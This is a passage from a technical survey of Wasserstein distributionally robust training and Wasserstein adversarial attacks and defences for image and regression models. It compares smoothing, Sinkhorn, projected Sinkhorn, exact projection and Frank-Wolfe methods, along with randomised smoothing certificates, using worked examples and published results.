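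S_μ never exceeds the maximum, because an average of exponentials cannot exceed the largest of them. For a certificate, this is an error in the wrong direction. Take the earlier cosine example with all the data at 0, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8415, where gradient ascent gave a false certificate of 0.4207. With ζ uniform between −π and π, smoothing gives:

| μ | Smoothed surrogate | Computed certificate |
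|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.043 | 0.377 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.441 |
| 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.457 |
| limit as μ → 0 | 0.039 | 0.460 |

Every certificate at a positive μ is false. At μ = 0.1, the certificate is even worse than the one from gradient ascent, and the smoothed surrogate is below the ordinary loss of 0 because the average gives no special weight to the unperturbed point.

Adding a proven bound on the gap makes the certificate valid again. With n equally likely candidates, the average is at least 1/n times the largest exponential, so the gap is at most μ log n. For a connected set of inputs, Liu and colleagues prove that it is at most

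2μ(K_h + m log((1 + 2D)/μ)),

where K_h is a Lipschitz constant of h, m is the number of input coordinates and D is the diameter of the set. In the cosine example at μ = 0.001 this comes to 0.024, and the corrected certificate of 0.481 is valid and only 5% too high.

The correction grows with the dimension. MNIST images have m = 784 and D = 28, so at μ = 0.001 the second term alone is about 17, while a classifier that guesses among ten digits has a cross-entropy of 2.3. Reducing the second term to 0.1 would require a μ of about 0.000004. The bound is loose, but the exact gap can also be large. If h peaks well inside the pixel range and decreases by half the squared distance from the peak, the exact gap at μ = 0.001 is about 2.0.

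These figures assume an exact average. Estimating the average from random candidates lowers the result further in expectation, because the expected logarithm of the sample average is lower than the logarithm of the true average.

### Changing the ball itself

Liu and colleagues use smoothing as a numerical method. They still target the worst-case risk over the Wasserstein ball, and they let μ shrink towards zero. In *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Gao and Xie (2021) get almost the same formula by changing the set of distributions the adversary may choose from.

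The two are related because S_μ is also the value of a game. Let the adversary scatter a data point over a whole distribution q of destinations, and charge it μ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from ζ. The most it can obtain is exactly S_μ, and the best q has a density proportional to exp(h/μ) relative to ζ. Wang and colleagues build a charge of this kind into the distance itself:

W_η(P₀, P) = min over couplings of { average transport cost + η · H }.

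Here H is the relative entropy of the coupling, measured against moving every data point to an independent draw from a reference measure ν. The entropy weight η ≥ 0 sets the price of concentrating the mass. The Sinkhorn ball of radius ρ contains all distributions with W_η(P₀, P) ≤ ρ, and the worst-case risk over it is

V_η(ρ) = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + γη E_P₀[ log E_ν[ exp( (ℓ(θ; Z) − γc(Z, Z₀)) / (γη) ) ] ] },

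where the outer average is over the data point Z₀ and the inner one is over the destination Z. This is log-mean-exp smoothing with μ = γη, so the amount of smoothing changes with the penalty. If ν covers the whole input space, the formula becomes the ordinary dual as η tends to zero. Wang and colleagues prove it for any measurable loss, under mild conditions on the cost and on ν.

If ν is a probability distribution, H is never negative, so the Sinkhorn distance is at least the average transport cost. The Sinkhorn ball then lies inside the Wasserstein ball of the same radius, so V_η(ρ) is at most V(ρ). A low V_η therefore certifies robustness within the Sinkhorn ball but not within the Wasserstein ball.

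In high dimensions, the two balls can be very different. When ν is continuous, sending a data point to a single destination makes H infinite, so a finite training sample lies outside its own Sinkhorn ball. If the cost is half the squared distance and ν is ordinary volume on the whole space, the ball is empty unless ρ is at least −(mη/2) log(2πη). At that radius, it contains only the sample blurred by Gaussian noise of variance η. For 784 pixels and η = 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel), the minimum radius is 10.85, of which transport accounts for 3.92 and entropy for 6.93.

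At the minimum radius, robust training is the same as training on noisy images. For a linear loss of slope 1, the worst-case risk exceeds the ordinary loss by √(2ρ̄), where ρ̄ is the amount by which ρ exceeds the minimum. The Wasserstein formula is the same with ρ in place of ρ̄, so the same ρ raises the worst-case risk by different amounts for the two balls.

Wang and colleagues regard the forced spreading as an advantage. Unlike the Wasserstein worst case for a finite sample, the Sinkhorn worst case has a continuous density, which they consider more plausible when the true distribution is continuous. This is a good argument when the uncertainty is in demand or asset returns, which are among their applications. It is weaker for tampering, because an attacker can choose one bad image and has no reason to spread probability over others.

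According to *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024), Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick studied a general regulariser in both the constraint and the objective, whereas Wang and colleagues regularise only the constraint. The paper calls the resulting guarantee for unseen data "inexact" because the regularised risk on the sample bounds only a proxy for the true expected loss. This happens because the regularised distance from a distribution to itself is no longer zero.

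To solve the Sinkhorn problem at a fixed γ, Wang and colleagues draw candidate inputs around each data point (from a Gaussian, if the transport cost is half the squared distance) and weight them by the exponential of their loss. The resulting gradient estimate is biased because the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. They reduce this bias with little extra computation by combining many small batches of candidates with a few large ones. The number of samples needed to come within δ of the minimum value then grows like 1/δ², up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/δ³ for the simple estimator. An outer search adjusts γ.

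This result requires the loss to be bounded and convex in the parameters, and the convexity requirement rules out neural networks. Liu and colleagues note that the analysis of the search over γ also assumes that the optimal γ is bounded away from zero. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, notes that analyses of dual methods often rely on bounded losses. Wang instead samples directly from the worst-case distribution, which makes that distribution available for stress testing.

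### A stochastic smoothing algorithm

Liu and colleagues optimise the parameters θ and the penalty γ together, with γ confined to the finite interval derived earlier. Each iteration of their algorithm

1. draws a batch of data points;
2. estimates, for each one, the gradient of S_μ, which is an average of the loss gradients at candidate inputs with weights proportional to exp(h/μ);
3. takes a gradient step in θ and γ and projects the result back into the allowed ranges;
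4. keeps μ or lowers it.

Because μ does not depend on γ, the slope of the smoothed objective stays bounded as γ approaches zero. In the Sinkhorn formula, γη is in the denominator, so the slope can grow without limit. This difference matters at large radii, where the best penalty γ is often small. But as μ decreases, the curvature of the smoothed objective in the parameters can grow like 1/μ, so the step size has to shrink in proportion to μ.

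Their convergence theorem does not require the loss to be concave, or even differentiable, in the input. It assumes a compact set of inputs, bounded parameters, and a loss whose gradient with respect to the parameters is bounded and Lipschitz. The gradient condition excludes ReLU networks, although the experiments use them.

Since the original objective can have kinks, the theorem uses notions of stationarity that allow for them. A point is Clarke stationary if some weighted average of the gradients around it is zero. It is Goldstein stationary to accuracy ε if some weighted average of the gradients within distance ε of it has length at most ε. For the smoothed problem with μ = ε, the algorithm reaches a root-mean-square gradient of ε in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε³, using data samples proportional to 1/ε⁵. For Goldstein stationarity of the original problem, iterations grow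 as 1/ε⁴ and samples as 1/ε⁶, up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε requires about 64 times as many samples. The theorem for WRM implies about 1/ε⁴ samples, but only at penalties above L.

With a suitable schedule for μ, every limit point of the approximate solutions is Clarke stationary with probability 1. For this class of problems, Clarke stationarity implies that no direction in parameter space lowers the objective at a first-order rate. The worst-case risk at such a point may still be high, and distant parameters may give a much lower risk.

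### A nearly optimal perturbation with a misleading gradient

Liu and colleagues show with an example that the training gradient at a perturbation can be wrong even when the perturbation is almost optimal. The model has two parameters, both zero, and the adversary picks z between −1 and 1. The loss is 1 whenever |z| ≥ ½ and dips to 0.99 at z = 0, so z = 0 is almost optimal. But the gradient with respect to the parameters is (0, 1) near z = 0, while it is (1, 0) for z ≥ ½ and (−1, 0) for z ≤ −½.

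The parameters are already optimal, since the two gradients at the true maximisers average to zero. An adversary that stops at z = 0 is within 0.01 of the maximum but reports the gradient (0, 1). Making the dip shallower brings this adversary as close to optimal as one likes without changing its gradient. The smoothed gradient behaves better once μ is small enough:

| μ | Candidates | Estimated gradient |
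|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 100 | (−0.007, 0.329) |
| 0.005 | 500 | (0.004, 0.121) |
| 0.002 | 800 | (−0.014, 0.021) |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | (−0.061, 0.006) |

The misleading second component disappears only when μ is well below the depth of the dip. A dip of 0.001 would need a μ about ten times smaller.

In this example, the wrong gradient does no harm, because a small step against it changes the parameters but leaves the worst-case loss at 1. This agrees with the convergence result of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, which covers losses convex in the parameters but not neural networks.

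### Experiments on noisy data

Liu and colleagues compared their method with a version of the Sinkhorn method and with plain gradient ascent–descent, which trains on the single point that ascent finds. In one test, they trained small regression networks against a pointwise adversary that could change each feature by up to 0.25, and added two standard attacks to the comparison as training methods. The table gives the mean squared error on noisy test data for three public data sets.

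| Training method | Space GA | MG | BodyFat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 0.214 | 0.351 | 0.043 |
| Sinkhorn | 0.214 | 0.351 | 0.043 |
| Plain ascent–descent | 1.173 | 1.036 | 0.785 |
| One-step gradient attack | 0.231 | 0.362 | 0.063 |
| Projected gradient attack | 0.212 | 0.344 | 0.041 |

Smoothing did no better than ordinary training with projected gradients, which had the lowest error on all three data sets. The poor results for plain ascent–descent are hard to interpret because the paper describes nearly the same inner search for it as for the projected gradient attack.

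They also trained image classifiers with a nominal 2-Wasserstein budget of δ = 10:

| Training method | Fashion-MNIST accuracy (%) | Hours | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 93.09 | 2.52 | 86.64 | 4.20 |
| Plain ascent–descent | 92.64 | 2.04 | 86.41 | 2.93 |
| Sinkhorn | 92.85 | 10.04 | 86.68 | 13.41 |

The accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point. The Sinkhorn method took three to four times as long as smoothing here and about eight times as long in the regression tests, although the two methods do almost the same work per step. The Sinkhorn method was run with four combinations of settings on images and nine on the regression data, which suggests that its times include the search over settings.

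These tests added random Laplace noise to the test data rather than using an attack. The noise was typically about 8% as long as the image itself for Fashion-MNIST and 1.6% for CIFAR-10. Random noise is much easier to resist than a perturbation of the same length chosen to raise the loss. In the regression tests, the noise in each feature was typically larger than the length of the whole feature vector, so a model gets a low error there mostly by ignoring its input. The experiments show that smoothing is practical and not much slower than plain ascent, but they don't show whether it helps against an adversary.

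### Finding a narrow peak by sampling

The smoothed surrogate takes every allowed input into account, so in principle it cannot miss a distant maximum. A finite set of random candidates can. Suppose the inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and h falls away from its peak like half the squared distance. The inputs with h within 0.005 of the maximum then form a ball of radius 0.1. If the ball lies inside the cube, uniform sampling needs on average this many draws to hit it once:

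| Input coordinates | Draws per hit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 5 | 19,000 |
| 10 | 4 billion |
| 784 | about 10^1437 |

Halving the tolerance multiplies the number by 2^(m/2), which is 32 for ten coordinates and about 10^118 for an MNIST image. Large radii make the problem worse because they require a lower penalty γ. For a loss between 0 and M, the region of useful moves has radius √(2M/γ), so halving γ also multiplies its volume by 2^(m/2).

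Liu and colleagues' theorem on the inner sampling reflects this growth. The number of candidates is proportional to 1/μ if the inputs whose objective values are within μ of the maximum fill a share of the space proportional to μ. For a quadratic peak in m dimensions, their bound grows like μ^(−m/2). The theorem also assumes exact random samples from the near-optimal set, which can't be obtained without first finding that set.

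The Sinkhorn method samples candidates from a Gaussian around the data point, which keeps them nearby, but long moves remain hard to sample. For a linear loss of slope 1, the worst-case distribution is centred at distance 1/γ from the data point, while the candidates have a standard deviation of √η in that direction. With η = 0.1, about one candidate in 18 gets that far when γ = 2, but only about one in eight billion does when γ = 0.5. Even in one dimension, the number of candidates needed grows roughly like exp(r²/(2η)), where r is the length of the move. A larger η makes long moves easier to sample but blurs the data more.

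In their image experiments, Liu and colleagues therefore use a local search. They run 15 steps of gradient ascent from near the clean image, then add random normal noise to the result to make eight candidates. They keep the ascent point and any candidates with a higher penalised loss. If the noise has variance 1 in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates, a candidate incurs a transport penalty of about 1,500γ before clipping to the allowed range. At γ = 1, no realistic gain in cross-entropy could offset this penalty, so only the ascent point would remain and the method would reduce to plain ascent–descent.

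Liu and colleagues discuss Langevin sampling, a more systematic option, but do not use it in their main theory. It follows the gradient of h/μ and adds fresh noise at every step. Known results guarantee convergence for some non-concave functions, such as a concave quadratic plus a bounded ripple. But if the ripple's highest and lowest values differ by b, the standard bound on the running time grows by a factor of e^(b/μ). For b = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 at μ = 0.01 and about 10^43 at μ = 0.001.

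## Wasserstein distance between single images

"Wasserstein adversarial training" can also refer to training in which the distance compares two images instead of two data distributions. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat an image as brightness spread over a grid of pixels. The adversary may move brightness between pixels, and each move is measured by the amount moved times the distance. They wanted a threat model that covers small shifts, rotations and distortions, which pixel norms describe badly.

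Most of this work dates from 2019 and 2020, and the accuracies below are for the networks and attacks of that time. The main relaxation uses the same entropic term as the one in the previous section. Here we can measure the error it introduces directly, because a later group found a fast way to solve the projection problem exactly.

### Moving brightness between pixels

Each image's pixel values are first scaled to add up to 1. A transport plan Π specifies how much brightness, Π_ij, moves from each pixel i to each pixel j. The unit cost C_ij is the Euclidean distance between the two pixels, in pixel widths. The Wasserstein distance between two images is the smallest total of Π_ij · C_ij over all plans that turn one image into the other. A radius of 0.1 therefore lets the adversary move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two. In colour images, brightness cannot move between channels.

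In a 4 × 4 image whose left column is white (value 1) and whose other pixels are black, shifting the column one pixel to the right changes eight pixels by the largest possible amount but moves all the brightness only one pixel. If instead the left half of the image is 0.1 and the right half is black, swapping the halves changes each pixel by only 0.1 but moves all the brightness two pixels.

| Change | Wasserstein distance | Largest pixel change | Euclidean length |
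|---|---|---|---|
| White column shifts by one pixel | 1 | 1 | 2.83 |
| Dim half swaps sides | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

This adversary is pointwise, with a separate budget ε for each image. The Wasserstein distance only replaces the norm that measures how far an image has moved. Wong and colleagues also distinguish their attack from Sinha and colleagues' method, which perturbs the data distribution. The radii are not comparable, because a radius around an image measures how many pixel widths brightness travels, while a radius around the data distribution measures changes in pixel values, averaged over the data set.

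### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues attack with projected gradient steps. After each step, the algorithm has an image w that may lie outside the ball around the original image x, and it needs the nearest image x̃ inside:

minimise ½‖w − x̃‖² over x̃ and Π, where Π carries x to x̃ and Σ Π_ij C_ij ≤ ε.

Projecting onto a Euclidean ball takes a single rescaling, but projecting onto a Wasserstein ball requires solving a convex problem with an unknown for every pair of pixels. An MNIST image has 614,656 unknowns and a CIFAR-10 image has about 3.1 million. An attack may need several hundred projections per image.

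The first relaxation adds an entropic term, η Σ Π_ij log Π_ij, which favours plans that spread brightness widely. The best plan then has the form

Π_ij = a_i · exp(−ψC_ij) · b_j,

with one factor for each source pixel, one for each destination and a price ψ per unit of transport cost. The algorithm, called projected Sinkhorn, repeats three updates:

1. rescale the factors a_i so that each pixel sends out exactly the brightness it has;
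2. rescale the factors b_j so that the brightness arriving at each pixel matches the current estimate of x̃;
3. raise ψ if the plan exceeds the budget, and lower it if the plan leaves some unspent.

The second relaxation lets brightness move only within a small square around its original pixel, 5 × 5 in the main experiments. Each pixel then has 25 possible destinations, so the transport plan for a CIFAR-10 image shrinks to 76,800 entries. A projection typically took 30 to 40 rounds, each taking about 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100 images.

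At a radius of 0.1, the attack reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. A radius of 0.01 was enough to make it misclassify a quarter of the images. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the attack at 0.1 to 76%, and accuracy on clean images was 80.7%. Another network, trained to be provably robust to changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, had 66% accuracy on clean images and 61% under the attack.

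### How the approximations weaken the attack

The entropic problem keeps the budget constraint, so its solution lies inside the ball, but it need not be the point nearest to w. The attack can therefore miss damage that a better adversary would do. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, measured the error on two random images of 400 pixels, 0.797 apart. They projected the second image onto balls around the first, and compared the resulting distance with the correct one:

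| Radius | Correct distance | Strong entropy | Medium entropy | Weak entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.267 | 0.402 | 0.437 |
| 1 | 0.797 | 0.356 | 0.498 | 0.555 |

At radius 1 the second image is already inside the ball, so a correct projection leaves it unchanged. Projected Sinkhorn blurs it and pulls it towards the centre. Even with weak entropy the result is 30% too close to the centre, compared with 13% at radius 0.5. The error is worse at the larger radius because w, the image being projected, is more often already inside the ball. The distance term is zero at w, so near w it does little to counter the entropic term. Lowering the entropy further caused numerical failures.

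The same pull undoes small gradient steps, so the attack makes progress only with large, unstable ones. On MNIST with a budget of 0.5, the images it produced were on average only 0.11 from the originals.

Limiting the transport plan to nearby pixels matters more as the budget grows. Brightness can move at most 2.83 pixels in a 5 × 5 square and 1.41 in a 3 × 3 square, so a budget above that limit adds nothing. Wong and colleagues found that with 3 × 3 squares the attack did not reduce a provably robust MNIST network's accuracy below 41%, even at a radius of 1.83. Squares of 5 × 5 and larger gave similar results, so limiting the plan to squares of those sizes probably had little effect on the attack at the radii they tested.

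### Exact projection and Frank–Wolfe steps

Wu and colleagues treat the transport plan as the variable and compute the image from it. A gradient step changes the plan, and the algorithm then looks for the nearest plan within the budget. As in the dual problem for distributions, a penalty per unit of transport can replace the budget. This leaves one small problem for each source pixel, which a sorting procedure solves exactly. Total transport falls as the penalty rises, so bisection can find the right penalty, and about 15 halvings of the interval were enough in practice. They call this method dual projection.

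Their second attack uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which needs no projection. It replaces the loss with its linear approximation, finds the permitted plan that maximizes this approximation, and moves the current plan part of the way towards that plan. The result stays within the budget because a weighted average of two permitted plans is also permitted.

The linear problem also has a multiplier on its transport budget, which can produce ties like those of the fixed-penalty relaxation. Suppose all the brightness is in one pixel, the adversary wants it in the next, and the budget is 0.5. The best plan moves half the brightness, but at the optimal multiplier, moving it and leaving it in place score equally, so a rounding error can move all of it and exceed the budget. Wu and colleagues add a small entropic term to break such ties, so this attack is still approximate. It runs two to three times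 as fast per round as dual projection.

They attacked the same standard CIFAR-10 network as Wong and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of images it still classified correctly.

| Radius | Projected Sinkhorn, original entropy | Projected Sinkhorn, weaker entropy | Frank–Wolfe | Dual projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 93.0 | 89.9 | 33.5 | 30.3 |
| 0.003 | 89.5 | 78.3 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
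| 0.005 | 85.7 | 65.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

With exact projection, attacks at a radius of 0.005 did about as much damage as the original attack did at 0.1. The new attacks also scaled to ImageNet, where a radius of 0.005 cut accuracy on 100 images from 72% to 7%.

Better projections also changed how the perturbations looked. Wong and colleagues had noticed that their perturbations traced the shapes in the image. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the entropic term, which makes every pixel spread its brightness over its neighbours. These flows cancel in regions of uniform brightness, so the change is visible only at edges. The exact attack moves a few pixels and produces no such outlines.

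Under the stronger attack, the CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had trained against their own attack kept only 41.2% accuracy at a radius of 0.005. A ball of radius 0.1 contains that smaller ball, so the true accuracy at 0.1 cannot be higher. The 76% reported in 2019 therefore reflected a weak attack. On MNIST, an attack using exact projection at a radius of 0.1 reduced accuracy to 1.1% for the trained network and 63.4% for an ordinary one, so training against the weaker attack had made the network more vulnerable to this one.

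Wu and colleagues trained with Frank–Wolfe attacks instead and reached 56.8% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.005, under the strongest of the three attacks. On MNIST they reached 59.7% at 0.5, compared with 0.6% for the older network. Their MNIST training used a radius of 0.3, and it collapsed when they tried 0.4 and 0.5.

### Brightness that vanishes or overflows

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found two faults in the 2019 formulation. The first is that the definition rescales every image so that its pixel values sum to 1, so dimming an image does not change its distance from the original. Dividing all the pixel values by 30 made the adversarially trained MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test images, at a Wasserstein distance of zero. Hu and colleagues therefore require the adversary to preserve total brightness. The 2019 algorithm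 already did this, although the definition did not require it.

The second fault is that Wong and colleagues clipped pixels when incoming brightness pushed them above the maximum of 1, which can move the image outside the Wasserstein ball. This seldom mattered for their attack because it used so little of its budget. With stronger attacks, clipping put images over budget by 50% on average, and sometimes by more than 200%. Clipping therefore overstates the adversary's strength, while the entropic term and the local plans understate it.

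Hu and colleagues add the upper limit on pixel values to the entropic projection, so clipping becomes unnecessary. They also take larger gradient steps and change pixels in proportion to the gradient, whereas the original attack used only the gradient's sign and changed every pixel by the same amount. On the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained, at a radius of about 0.13, accuracy was 94% under the original attack and 39% under theirs. With larger steps alone it was 88%, so most of the improvement came from the new step direction.

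Wu and colleagues ignore the pixel limit during the attack and enforce it once at the end, which weakens the attack. On the ordinary MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, enforcing the limit raised accuracy under dual projection from 42.6% to 63.4%. On the older trained network, accuracy under the corrected Frank–Wolfe attack rose with the radius, from 4.8% at 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack cannot rise with the radius, so the corrected attack missed successful perturbations that a smaller radius already allowed.

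Robustness to this adversary brought little robustness to the natural changes that had motivated it. Hu and colleagues tested networks trained against their stronger attack on shifted, rotated and blurred images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a mild blur rose from 35.1% to 69.5%, but accuracy on images shifted by a fifth of their width fell from 93.6% to 81.7%. On MNIST, accuracy under the same shift was 48.3% without the defence and 49.3% with it.

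Shifting a whole image by one pixel moves it a Wasserstein distance of about 1, while the exact attack fools a standard CIFAR-10 network almost completely at a radius of 0.005. A ball large enough to contain the shift also contains vast numbers of irregular rearrangements that are much harder to resist. Hu and colleagues suggest restricting the adversary to smooth movements, in which neighbouring pixels move together, but the constraint they consider is not convex.

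### Certificates from noisy flows

Many methods for certifying a network start from an interval of possible values for each pixel and follow these intervals through the layers. Wong and colleagues explain why this fails for Wasserstein perturbations. If an image has 100 equally bright pixels, the adversary can empty any one of them into a neighbour within a Wasserstein distance of 0.01. As the permitted distance grows, the interval for every pixel therefore soon covers nearly all possible values, even though that distance would not allow the adversary to empty all the pixels at once.

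*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) avoids intervals by adding random noise to the flow of brightness between neighbouring pixels. If a row of four pixels changes from brightness 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 to 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, a flow of 0.5 crosses each of the first two borders, and the total of 1 is the Wasserstein distance. On a two-dimensional grid, many flows produce the same change, and the smallest total flow equals the Wasserstein distance when the distance between pixels is measured along rows and columns. A bound for the Euclidean version follows, but it is weaker by a factor of √2.

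Their classifier draws independent Laplace noise of standard deviation σ for every border, applies these flows to the image, and asks an ordinary network for a label. It repeats this 10,000 times and returns the most frequent label. A perturbation of the image shifts the centre of the noise, and the Laplace distribution limits how much a shift of a given total size can change any probability. If the winning label has probability s, no perturbation can change it within the radius

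(σ/4) · log(s/(1 − s)).

With σ = 0.01 and s = 0.99, this gives a radius of 0.0115. Since s is estimated from a sample, each certificate holds with 95% confidence, and even if all 10,000 votes agree, the certified radius is only about 0.02 at this noise level. More noise raises the first factor but makes the network less accurate, which lowers s.

| Data set | Best noise level σ | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Median certified radius |
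|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 97.98 | 0.0132 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.57 | 0.000223 |

The median counts only correct labels, so at least half of the test images are correctly labeled and certified at this radius. The MNIST radius corresponds to moving 1.3% of the image's brightness by one pixel, and the CIFAR-10 radius to moving about 0.02%. These certificates cover every transport plan within the radius, including non-local ones.

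Adding noise to each pixel separately gave a best median of 0.0062 on MNIST, less than half the median with noise in the flows. Levine and Feizi explain the difference using the total brightness of a square patch. Flows inside the patch don't change its total, so only the noise along its edge matters. Pixel noise accumulates over the whole area. The network can therefore tolerate more noise in the flows.

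Under the projected Sinkhorn attack, their MNIST classifier withstood a median radius about a hundred times as large as the certified one. Part of that gap must come from the certificate and part from the attack, which later work showed to be weak. For CIFAR-10, the exact attack allows a rough comparison, though on a different network. It reduced the standard network to 30.3% accuracy at a radius of 0.001, four to five times the certified median.

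*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied Wasserstein smoothing to time series. The smoothing improved accuracy somewhat against small attacks, but gave no reasonable defence in two examples with perturbations of about 0.06.
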